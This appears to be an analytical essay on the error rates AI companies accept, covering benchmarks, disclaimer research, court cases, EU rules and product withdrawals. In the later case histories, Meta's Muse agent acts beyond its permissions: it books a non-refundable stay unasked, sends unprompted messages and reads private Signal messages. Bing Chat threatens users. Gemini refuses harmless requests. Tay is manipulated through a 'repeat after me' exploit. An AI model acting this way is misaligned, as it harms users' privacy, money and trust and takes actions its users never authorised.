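Close competitors don't have similar error rates on one widely used test, though they presumably would if competition largely determined how many errors companies accept. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes the test's 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. Models must answer from memory, without web access, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

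Artificial Analysis then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 20% of its responses were wrong.

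The autumn 2026 results use a revised test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

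The gap looks smaller but still large when measured as a share of all questions. The last column below and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are derived from the scores Artificial Analysis published.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
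| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than either Google model but also gets far more wrong. The best choice for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the two are equal, Carbon is the best choice. Opus is best only if the harm is less than about 60% of the good, as it might be for someone brainstorming for a quiz. Argon is best only if the harm is more than about four times the good, as it might be for someone looking up a drug dose.

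A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate is not enough to make a model good. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, at 1%.

None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the questions are so hard that only an expert would probably know the answers, and many chatbots can look things up. OpenAI's figure of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra is less than a tenth of Artificial Analysis's figure, but it comes from a different test that outsiders know little about. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that the figure on OpenAI's launch page changed from 4.2% to 2% and back again within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed how many items the test contained.

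The models also differed in availability. Google opened Argon to paying users only in mid-October, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), and Carbon was still limited to selected users when Artificial Analysis published its 11% rate. A rate for a model that few people can use is weaker evidence of what a company accepts in a mass-market product.

Even so, companies evidently have some freedom to choose the error rate they accept. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI sell to many of the same customers and can test one another's models as soon as they come out, yet one company's model guesses wrongly nearly 15 times as often as another's. That gap would be hard to explain if competition forced every company to tolerate the same high error rate.

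Changes within each company support the same conclusion. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon on the earlier version of the test. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, also on the earlier version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the revised test, it then rose from 50% to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These companies were competing hard throughout, so competition alone can't explain such large changes in both directions.

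The changes in error rates reflect both better technology and a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering correctly. Argon answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so part of Google's improvement may have come from declining more often. GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol but answered 4 percentage points more questions correctly.

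Competition could still be raising all of these rates. The differences between companies don't show what error rate any of them would accept without rivals. A company with a rate of 50% might have reached 30% if it could have waited another three months, and a company with a rate of 4% might have reached 2%. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same company as the pressure on it changed.

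The scores that companies compete on may also affect how often their models guess. Jackson and colleagues point out that most tests give a model credit for a lucky guess and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a company that wants to top those rankings has a reason to let its models guess. AA-Omniscience, however, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and it counts towards Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. When Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra in that ranking in September 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed Google's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

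## Whether beta labels and disclaimers change what users and courts tolerate

Companies seldom publish the error rates they accept, but many tell users to expect some errors. In small print, Google asks readers of AI Overviews to double-check them, and ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes. A beta label or disclaimer might let a company launch with more errors if users forgive a product that came with a warning and courts excuse the company that gave it. Failures would then cost the company less, and in the models of release dates a lower cost of failure raises the accepted error rate. Warned users might also check answers and catch mistakes before they cause harm.

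### How many errors people say they would accept

People's tolerance for errors depends on what an error does to them. Kay, Patel and Kientz showed this in *How Good is 85%?* (2015) by asking 50 people about imaginary products at 16 levels of accuracy. One product was a home alarm that recognizes strangers. People cared more about catching every intruder than about avoiding false alarms when the alarm texted the owner, but cared about the two roughly equally when it called the police. One extra point on a 100-point accuracy score typically raised the odds that someone would find a product acceptable by about 20%.

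Kay and colleagues then asked 22 people about weather forecasts for Seattle, using records of how often each forecaster had been right about rain. People rated the forecasts they already used more leniently than imaginary forecasts of the same accuracy. They also reacted less to differences in accuracy than their answers about imaginary forecasts would predict. People may therefore get used to errors they would have rejected in advance, which is mildly encouraging for a company that wants to release early. But the participants had presumably stopped using any forecast they found unacceptable, and most wrong forecasts led to nothing worse than getting wet.

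When asked directly, people often accept fewer errors from AI than from other people. A Copenhagen hospital's new AI tool for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays got its first patient wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report that the team then polled staff at a morning meeting. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of reports by humans but only 6.8% of reports by AI. They included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, and all worked in one department.

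The tool's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, nearly twice the rate the staff said they would accept from AI. Human readers had error rates of 10% to 14% on the same kind of task. The department was using the tool anyway to sort patients without immediate supervision, although a specialist later read every image. The error rate people call acceptable in a poll may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate they tolerate at work.

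Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* forgave radiologists more readily than AI for missing a cancer. Most expected technology in healthcare to make no mistakes. Two pointed out that an AI's error could repeat across many patients, while one radiologist could miss only a few cases in a day.

The preference for human error looks weaker when people have to make trade-offs. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports how patients with an eye condition ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. They cared much more about the error rate and having a second check than about whether a person or an AI made the decision, and they hardly minded which of the two did the checking. Ranking options is closer to a real choice than answering a question about AI in general, so the rankings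 are probably the better guide to what patients would accept.

### Preparing users for mistakes

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested whether people are more forgiving of an AI's mistakes if they know what to expect. The study used an email assistant that highlighted sentences that seemed to ask for a meeting. It was right half the time, while people in earlier trials had expected about 75%. One version's errors were mostly false alarms, and the other's were mostly missed requests.

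Before using the assistant, some participants saw a gauge that gave the assistant's accuracy as 50%. Others saw examples of its decisions or got a slider that controlled how readily it highlighted sentences. The rest got a combination of these aids or none. The researchers recruited 400 people and excluded 75 who failed attention checks. The table shows how willing participants with one aid or none were to accept the assistant after using it, on a seven-point scale.

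| Assistant's usual mistake | No aid | One aid |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6.02 | 5.57 |
| Missed requests | 4.56 | 5.23 |

Only the increase in the second row is statistically significant. In the first row, which shows a fall, the people who got an aid had started out slightly less keen on the assistant. With both versions combined, the aids made no clear difference.

The slider contributed most clearly to the gain of two-thirds of a point among people whose assistant missed requests. The gauge is the closest of the three aids to a disclaimer, but the evidence that it helped was weaker and came from only 16 people. A gauge reading 50% is also far more informative than a beta label.

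The kind of mistake mattered about as much as the preparation. People thought the version with false alarms was 13 percentage points more accurate than the version that missed requests, although both were right half the time. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this is because people can easily ignore a mistaken highlight but have to schedule the meeting by hand when a request is missed.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) found that people's estimates of a program's accuracy depend on which mistakes it makes. The program classified 30 sentences and got eight wrong, an accuracy of 73%. People estimated 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences and 78% when they were on sentences that nobody could classify. A company could therefore win more tolerance by removing the obvious errors first, without adding any warning. For a chatbot, that might leave mainly the errors that users are least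 likely to notice.

### Do warnings make people check?

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75% reported doing so at least sometimes.

These are self-reports, and they may be too flattering. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% reported checking when something looked wrong or contradicted what they knew. Checking only in those cases would not catch a plausible falsehood.

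Respondents disliked general reminders that AI can make mistakes and preferred prompts to verify the results. One of the sample notices began "Our app is in beta", but the survey measured whether people liked the wording, not whether it made them forgive more errors. Some wanted information that such notices don't give, and one wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." Three of the five researchers worked at Google, which has an interest in notices that its customers like.

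Warnings look less effective in experiments that measure what people do. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how far medical students followed diagnostic advice.

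*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that those students gave the advice less weight than people in such experiments usually do. They were already wary, so the warning may have added little scepticism. A more trusting public might react more strongly to a warning.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which 400 people answered logic and estimation problems with an AI model's help. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced over-reliance on the model in at least some versions of the test. But the measures generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after making poor decisions about when to rely on the model.

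A warning can lead users to reject many correct answers if it doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong. If 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right and a warning leads users to reject a tenth of them at random, they will on average reject nine right answers and one wrong one.

More specific help seems to work better. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people caught more errors when they knew where an AI system tended to fail, and they relied less on wrong answers when the system cited sources. But citations help only if they support the answer, and in Oumi's tests the citations in Google's AI Overviews often didn't.

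Users' own reports of how a warning affected them are unreliable. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer and some without. On average, people rated the influence of a bold disclaimer at 3.40 out of 5, and they still rated its influence at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference either, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

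Users may also be poor at correcting a chatbot even when it performs well alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A company that measures only its model's errors could therefore greatly underestimate how often users reach the wrong conclusion.

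### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers have largely disappeared from AI models' answers to medical questions, which suggests that they don't earn companies much forgiveness, since companies would presumably keep them if they did. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked each of a series of models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

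| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Two of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, never gave a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues tested the models in early 2025 through the developer interface, so they did not count any fixed notice on a chatbot's website. Some companies may have moved their warnings from the answers to such notices rather than dropping them.

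The figures for medical images are less convincing. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of responses in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images in 2025, depending on the type of image. A simple average of their results for the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is a much smaller fall.

Even when disclaimers were common, their frequency did not closely match the danger of a mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone.

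Among the models that interpreted images, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers. Companies may see less need to warn people as their models improve, although newer models could have become more accurate and less cautious for separate reasons. Companies may also drop warnings because users dislike them, especially if a rival's chatbot answers without any. Competition would then reduce warnings whether or not it reduced errors.

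### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Disclaimers would be much more valuable to companies if courts accepted them as a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal explained step by step why a company was liable for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

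The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care
- the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading
- Air Canada had been negligent in making it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

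The decision doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so it doesn't settle whether one would have protected Air Canada. A warning would have mattered most to the fourth point, since a customer who has been told not to trust a chatbot may find it harder to show that trusting it was reasonable. The tribunal's view of double-checking suggests that a vague notice would not have been enough. Contract terms might have protected the airline better, but its argument based on them failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy.

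The legal standard also allows some errors, because it requires a company to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that every answer is right. An airline with good test results might have been able to defend an occasional mistake, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

A ruling like this costs a company little if few customers sue. Suppose a chatbot misleads 10,000 people, each loses C$650, and 1% of them win C$812 each. The company pays about C$81,000, or roughly C$8 per person misled, while the customers lose a total of C$6.5 million before any compensation.

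### Who pays in other cases

Warnings did help OpenAI in a later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled against Walters, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the claim as fact. The court also found that Walters had not proved fault by OpenAI or recoverable damages.

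The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because an airline's customer has good reason to trust the airline about its own fares, while a journalist researching a lawsuit with a general-purpose chatbot has much less reason to trust its answers. The legal claims were also different. But *Walters* also shows a problem with disclaimers, since the journalist had seen the warning and the person whose reputation was at risk had not.

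Lawyers who file court documents containing cases invented by AI have had less success blaming the software. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts, in cases such as *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), have treated these filings as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. One public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings worldwide by mid-May 2026. When a court punishes the lawyer, the chatbot's maker pays nothing, as one would expect when a notice tells users to check the answers.

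Advertising can undermine a disclaimer. If a company promotes a product as reliable, customers have less reason to check its answers. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order, with a $193,000 penalty, against DoNotPay, which had marketed a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses some of these risks before launch. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it medical questions.

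Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to reduce its dangers until the remaining, or *residual*, risk is acceptable. The maker must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate. It must also give the organizations that use the system the information they need, but a warning cannot replace a safer design.

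The Act sets no maximum error rate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must state in the instructions, and Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The maker of a hiring tool, for example, would have to decide before testing what share of qualified applicants the tool may wrongly reject, and be ready to justify that limit to regulators. This comes close to requiring makers to write down the error rate they accept. OpenAI's system cards do not state an accepted rate for factual errors.

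Article 50 sets a lighter duty for ordinary chatbots. Their makers must ensure people know they are dealing with AI, but don't have to say how often it is wrong.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026 for most covered systems and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

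### Whether labels raise the accepted error rate

A company that shifts the cost of errors to users can accept a higher error rate. In the earlier launch example, a disclaimer that cut the company's cost of failures by 10% would raise the accepted rate only from 0.1% to about 0.11%, while one that halved the cost would double the rate to 0.2%.

For consumer chatbots, the smaller rise is probably closer to the truth. General warnings have had little consistent effect on how people behave, and few mistakes reach a court, with or without a label. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because none of these studies compared a company's launch decisions with and without a disclaimer.

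If nine of 100 answers are wrong, a user who follows the warning and spends two minutes checking each answer will spend more than three hours to find at most nine errors, or about 22 minutes per error if they find them all. The company does not pay for that time. A user who ignores the warning saves the three hours but accepts the nine errors.

Disclaimers probably raise accepted error rates most in products for lawyers, doctors and other professionals, who already have a duty to check their work. The maker of a legal research tool can leave more invented cases in its output if judges fine the lawyers who cite them. Customers can push the rate back down only if they can tell before buying which tool invents fewer cases.

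## Chatbots and AI features withdrawn or repaired after public failures

When an AI product fails in public, its maker has to decide again how much failure to accept. A company that keeps the product on sale during repairs either tolerates the error rate or expects to lower it soon. When companies withdraw a product instead, they have usually learned that its failures are more frequent or more damaging to them than they expected.

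Microsoft and Google have each withdrawn one AI product and repaired another. Comparing decisions made by the same company avoids differences between companies, but the technology and the market changed between the two decisions.

### Microsoft's Tay and Bing Chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and described it as an experiment in conversation. Within 16 hours it had posted about 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler or insulted feminists. Users found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", and it also produced offensive tweets of its own. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

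Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research published an apology, in which he said that Microsoft had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay. Microsoft also had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people were using and which Lee considered a great success, but that experience had evidently not prepared the company for American Twitter users. Lee admitted "a critical oversight" about the kind of attack Tay met, in which a group of users worked together to make it offensive.

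After Tay failed, Lee wrote that to get AI right, a company has to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during a test, and it flooded its followers with the same message until the company took it down again. In December 2016, Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which avoided politics and religion.

Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list try a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023. It told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or insisted that the year was 2022. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

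Some of this had come up before the launch, when Microsoft tested earlier versions in India under the name Sydney. In November 2022, a user there complained on the company's support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. The complaint doesn't show that anyone who approved the launch had read it.

Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up in the first week. It also found that trouble tended to start in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February, the day after Roose's article appeared, the company limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day.

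The limit was crude, but engineers could apply it without retraining the model. Most users lost little, because according to Microsoft the vast majority found what they wanted within five questions. The company raised the limit to six after four days, to 15 by mid-March and to 30 by June. By then it allowed longer conversations than the ones that had first gone wrong, presumably because it had improved the chatbot's behaviour in other ways.

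A limit on conversation length would not have fixed Tay, which could fail in its first reply. Tay's offensive tweets were also public, so anyone could copy them, while Bing Chat's worst replies stayed private unless a user published them. Microsoft therefore had a stronger reason to keep Bing Chat available and an easier way to do so.

### Google's images of people and AI Overviews

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to the chatbot it was about to rename Gemini. About three weeks later, users noticed that the chatbot drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943 and sometimes refused to draw white people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating any images of people. The rest of Gemini, including other kinds of images, stayed available.

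Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible for search, explained the fault in a post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of footballers may not want to see only one ethnic group. But the tuning made no exception for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

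An average error rate could have hidden this fault. If 1% of requests were for historical scenes and half of the resulting images were wrong, only 0.5% of all images would be faulty, which might look acceptable in a launch report. But anyone who had heard about the problem could reproduce it within a few attempts, so new examples kept appearing.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a few days after the withdrawal that he hoped to restore Gemini's images of people within a few weeks, but it took six months. When the feature returned in late August, Google offered it first to paying users in English and still did not allow realistic pictures of identifiable people. Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the return, but had also written that he couldn't promise Gemini would never "generate embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results". Google therefore expected to accept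 some failures even after the repair, though Raghavan gave no rate.

In May 2024, while that feature was still off, Google put AI Overviews at the top of search results for users across the United States. Within two weeks, people were sharing one overview with advice to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, and another with advice to eat at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

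Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published an explanation on 30 May. Google had asked testers to provoke failures, checked the overviews on typical searches and tried them on a share of live traffic. Volunteers had also used an earlier version for a year. But tests on typical searches easily miss rare ones, and practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the overview had little to draw on from the web except the joke.

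Reid also wrote that some of the strange searches seemed designed to produce errors, and that many of the screenshots were fake. She said Google had made more than a dozen changes, including detecting nonsensical questions better, using less satire, and relying less on forum posts where they might mislead. It had also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search where they had not been helpful.

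That last change amounts to a small withdrawal, because Google can drop an AI overview for a risky question and show its ordinary search results instead. Most users will hardly notice. Google had no such fallback for pictures of people, since a user who asks for a picture of a soldier and doesn't get one receives nothing in its place.

Reid said that overviews had violated Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million different searches, and that in Google's tests they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page passages Google had long quoted above its search results. The policy figure is a poor measure of false answers, since a wrong date or a bad recipe need not violate any policy. The comparison with snippets is more useful because it suggests that Google accepted roughly the error rate it already had, but Reid did not give that rate. In early 2026, Oumi tested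 overviews on harder questions than most people ask and found that 9% were wrong.

### Meta's Muse

Muse, the most recent case, is an AI agent from Meta that can read a user's email, book appointments and shop online. The outcome of the case is still open. Pearl (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* that Muse launched on 8 September 2026 and topped the US chart for iPhone downloads. Meta offered it only to adults and stressed its protections, as the ABC News headline *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reflects. The feature that makes phone calls for users was labelled beta.

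The first withdrawal came within six weeks. Muse let users share conversations through links, and researchers could open 6,800 of them, some containing companies' internal documents. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 20 October that Meta had suspended the feature. According to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026), the firm Claroc told Meta about the problem on 8 October, so Meta took at most 12 days to suspend sharing. Meta kept the agent itself on the market.

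Meta's staff were meanwhile finding other faults. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters investigation dated 18 November, drew on more than two dozen internal posts. One employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. Others received messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed. Constantin (2026), in *An extreme privacy violation*, a summary of the Reuters report, noted that Muse also booked one employee a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

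Meta staff feared that Muse was mixing up accounts. Reuters could not establish whether it had sent one user another person's bank balance or made the balance up. Sharing a real balance would have been a serious data breach, affecting people who might never learn of it, whereas an invented one would have been a single false message to one user. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that the company had already dealt with them.

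In early November, an employee in Meta's Superintelligence team had given colleagues a more detailed version of that explanation. He said that Muse's built-in instructions push it to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response. These inventions, he added, tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. If he was right, at least some of these errors came from a feature meant to bring people back to the app. Meta could probably have stopped many of them by turning off unprompted messages, much as Microsoft shortened conversations, but fewer people might then have returned each day.

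Another complaint is harder to explain as invention. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not knowingly connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters then reproduced the result with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone through those notifications, and on a Mac through Apple's tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

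Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta also told TechCrunch that employee testing is meant to produce this kind of feedback, and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026). That may explain some of the stray messages, which ordinary users might never have seen. It is a weaker explanation for the access to Signal, which Reuters reproduced with testers from outside Meta.

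The evidence isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because two dozen posts from an unknown number of employees could reflect either a rare fault or a common one that few people reported. Even a rare fault would reach many people. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* put the number of accounts at 11.2 million in late November, and Meta has disclosed that about a quarter of account holders, or roughly 2.8 million people, use Muse on a given day. If one in 10,000 of them received an invented message each day, there would be 280 such messages a day.

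By the end of November, Meta had withdrawn one feature, said that it had fixed many of the invented messages, and kept Muse on the market. After a magazine columnist alleged that Muse had read his private chats, Apple changed its operating system in the week of the Reuters report to give people more control over the data that agents use. Montana's attorney general then opened an investigation with other states and demanded records on how Muse collects data. Meta has 30 days to respond, so the deadline is late December at the latest.

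Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that the industry doesn't need common safety standards because companies already want consumers' trust and fear lawsuits. So far the loss of trust has not visibly hurt Muse. Paul reported more than 10 million downloads in mid-November, and 96.7 KISS FM estimated 14 million about a week later. But few users would have known about the faults before the report, and the legal risk is only beginning to emerge. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms hold them responsible for what the agent does.

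### Five more failures

The other well-documented cases range from a start-up's chatbot to a single feature on the iPhone.

| Product | Earlier precaution or label | Failure | Time to action | Company's explanation | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot from Scatter Lab | Six months of beta testing | Hateful remarks about gay and disabled people | Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, about three weeks after launch | The chatbot was still learning | A new version in October 2022 |
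| Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing | Warnings that it could invent facts | False text that read like real science | Meta withdrew the demo in November 2022, after three days | A pause in response to feedback | No public demo, though researchers could still get the model |
| Apple's summaries of news alerts | Beta label | False headlines under the BBC's name | Apple withdrew them in January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC complained | Beta features improve with feedback | Summaries with a stronger warning, in September 2025 |
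| Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, July 2025 | A promise in May to review changes to its instructions | Posts praising Hitler | xAI paused text replies after about 16 hours | A faulty update had restored old instructions | Text replies, within days |
| Grok, January 2026 | Rules against pornographic images of real people | Sexualized images of women and children | xAI added restrictions on 9 and 14 January | Lapses in safeguards | Image editing with tighter limits |

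Scatter Lab had also trained Lee Luda on private messages that people had given to another of its apps. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000) after finding that it had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without proper consent. Better filters could not fix this problem, so the company also needed different training data, which helps explain why Lee Luda was offline for 21 months.

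Apple was slow partly because the summaries ran on customers' phones, so the remedy had to wait for a software update. It also tried a smaller repair first, promising in early January only to make clearer which alerts were summaries. Ten days later, in a test version of its software, it turned summaries off for news and entertainment apps but kept them for other alerts. The BBC appeared to be the source of the false headlines, including one that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. It could complain loudly, so it had much more power to force a withdrawal than someone whom a chatbot misleads in private.

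Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica 13 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Both models invented references, but ChatGPT quickly won millions of users. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who are unusually likely to notice an invented paper and object. Meta's own tests had also shown many errors. According to its paper on the model, Galactica correctly recalled 68.2% of a set of equations, compared with 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, but still missed almost a third. OpenAI had made a broader and vaguer promise with ChatGPT, and its users seem to have forgiven more errors.

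xAI's explanation of the July 2025 failure describes how a small edit can spoil a product. The restored instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When those posts were extremist, Grok's replies could be too. xAI removed the instructions, apologized and restored text replies. It also launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the offensive posts, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

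The January 2026 failure was far larger. Users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women to undress them or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, out of 4.6 million images in total, and that about 23,000 of the sexualized images appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the tool on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but left subscribers able to do so. By the time the company blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

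In the summer of 2026, Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day, and Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week, according to Stan (2026) in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. Stan attributes both withdrawals to a two-year rush by large companies to put generative AI into every product. Both companies had made similar withdrawals before.

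### Why some products stayed on sale

On the public record, failure rates don't explain which companies withdrew their products and which repaired them. Of these products, only Grok's image tool has a usable outside estimate of its failure rate from the time of the failure. The estimate was about 65% of images, yet xAI kept the tool. Microsoft never published the share of Tay's tweets that were offensive. A share of 1% would mean 960 offensive tweets, but the actual share could have been much lower.

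Offensiveness also doesn't explain why companies withdrew some products and repaired others. Tay and Grok both praised Hitler on Twitter (now X), but Microsoft withdrew Tay for good, while xAI had Grok answering in text again within days. Apple withdrew news summaries that were false but rarely offensive. Visibility mattered in every case, because a company seldom explains or withdraws a product over a fault that the public hasn't noticed. It therefore helps to explain why companies acted more than why they chose withdrawal or repair.

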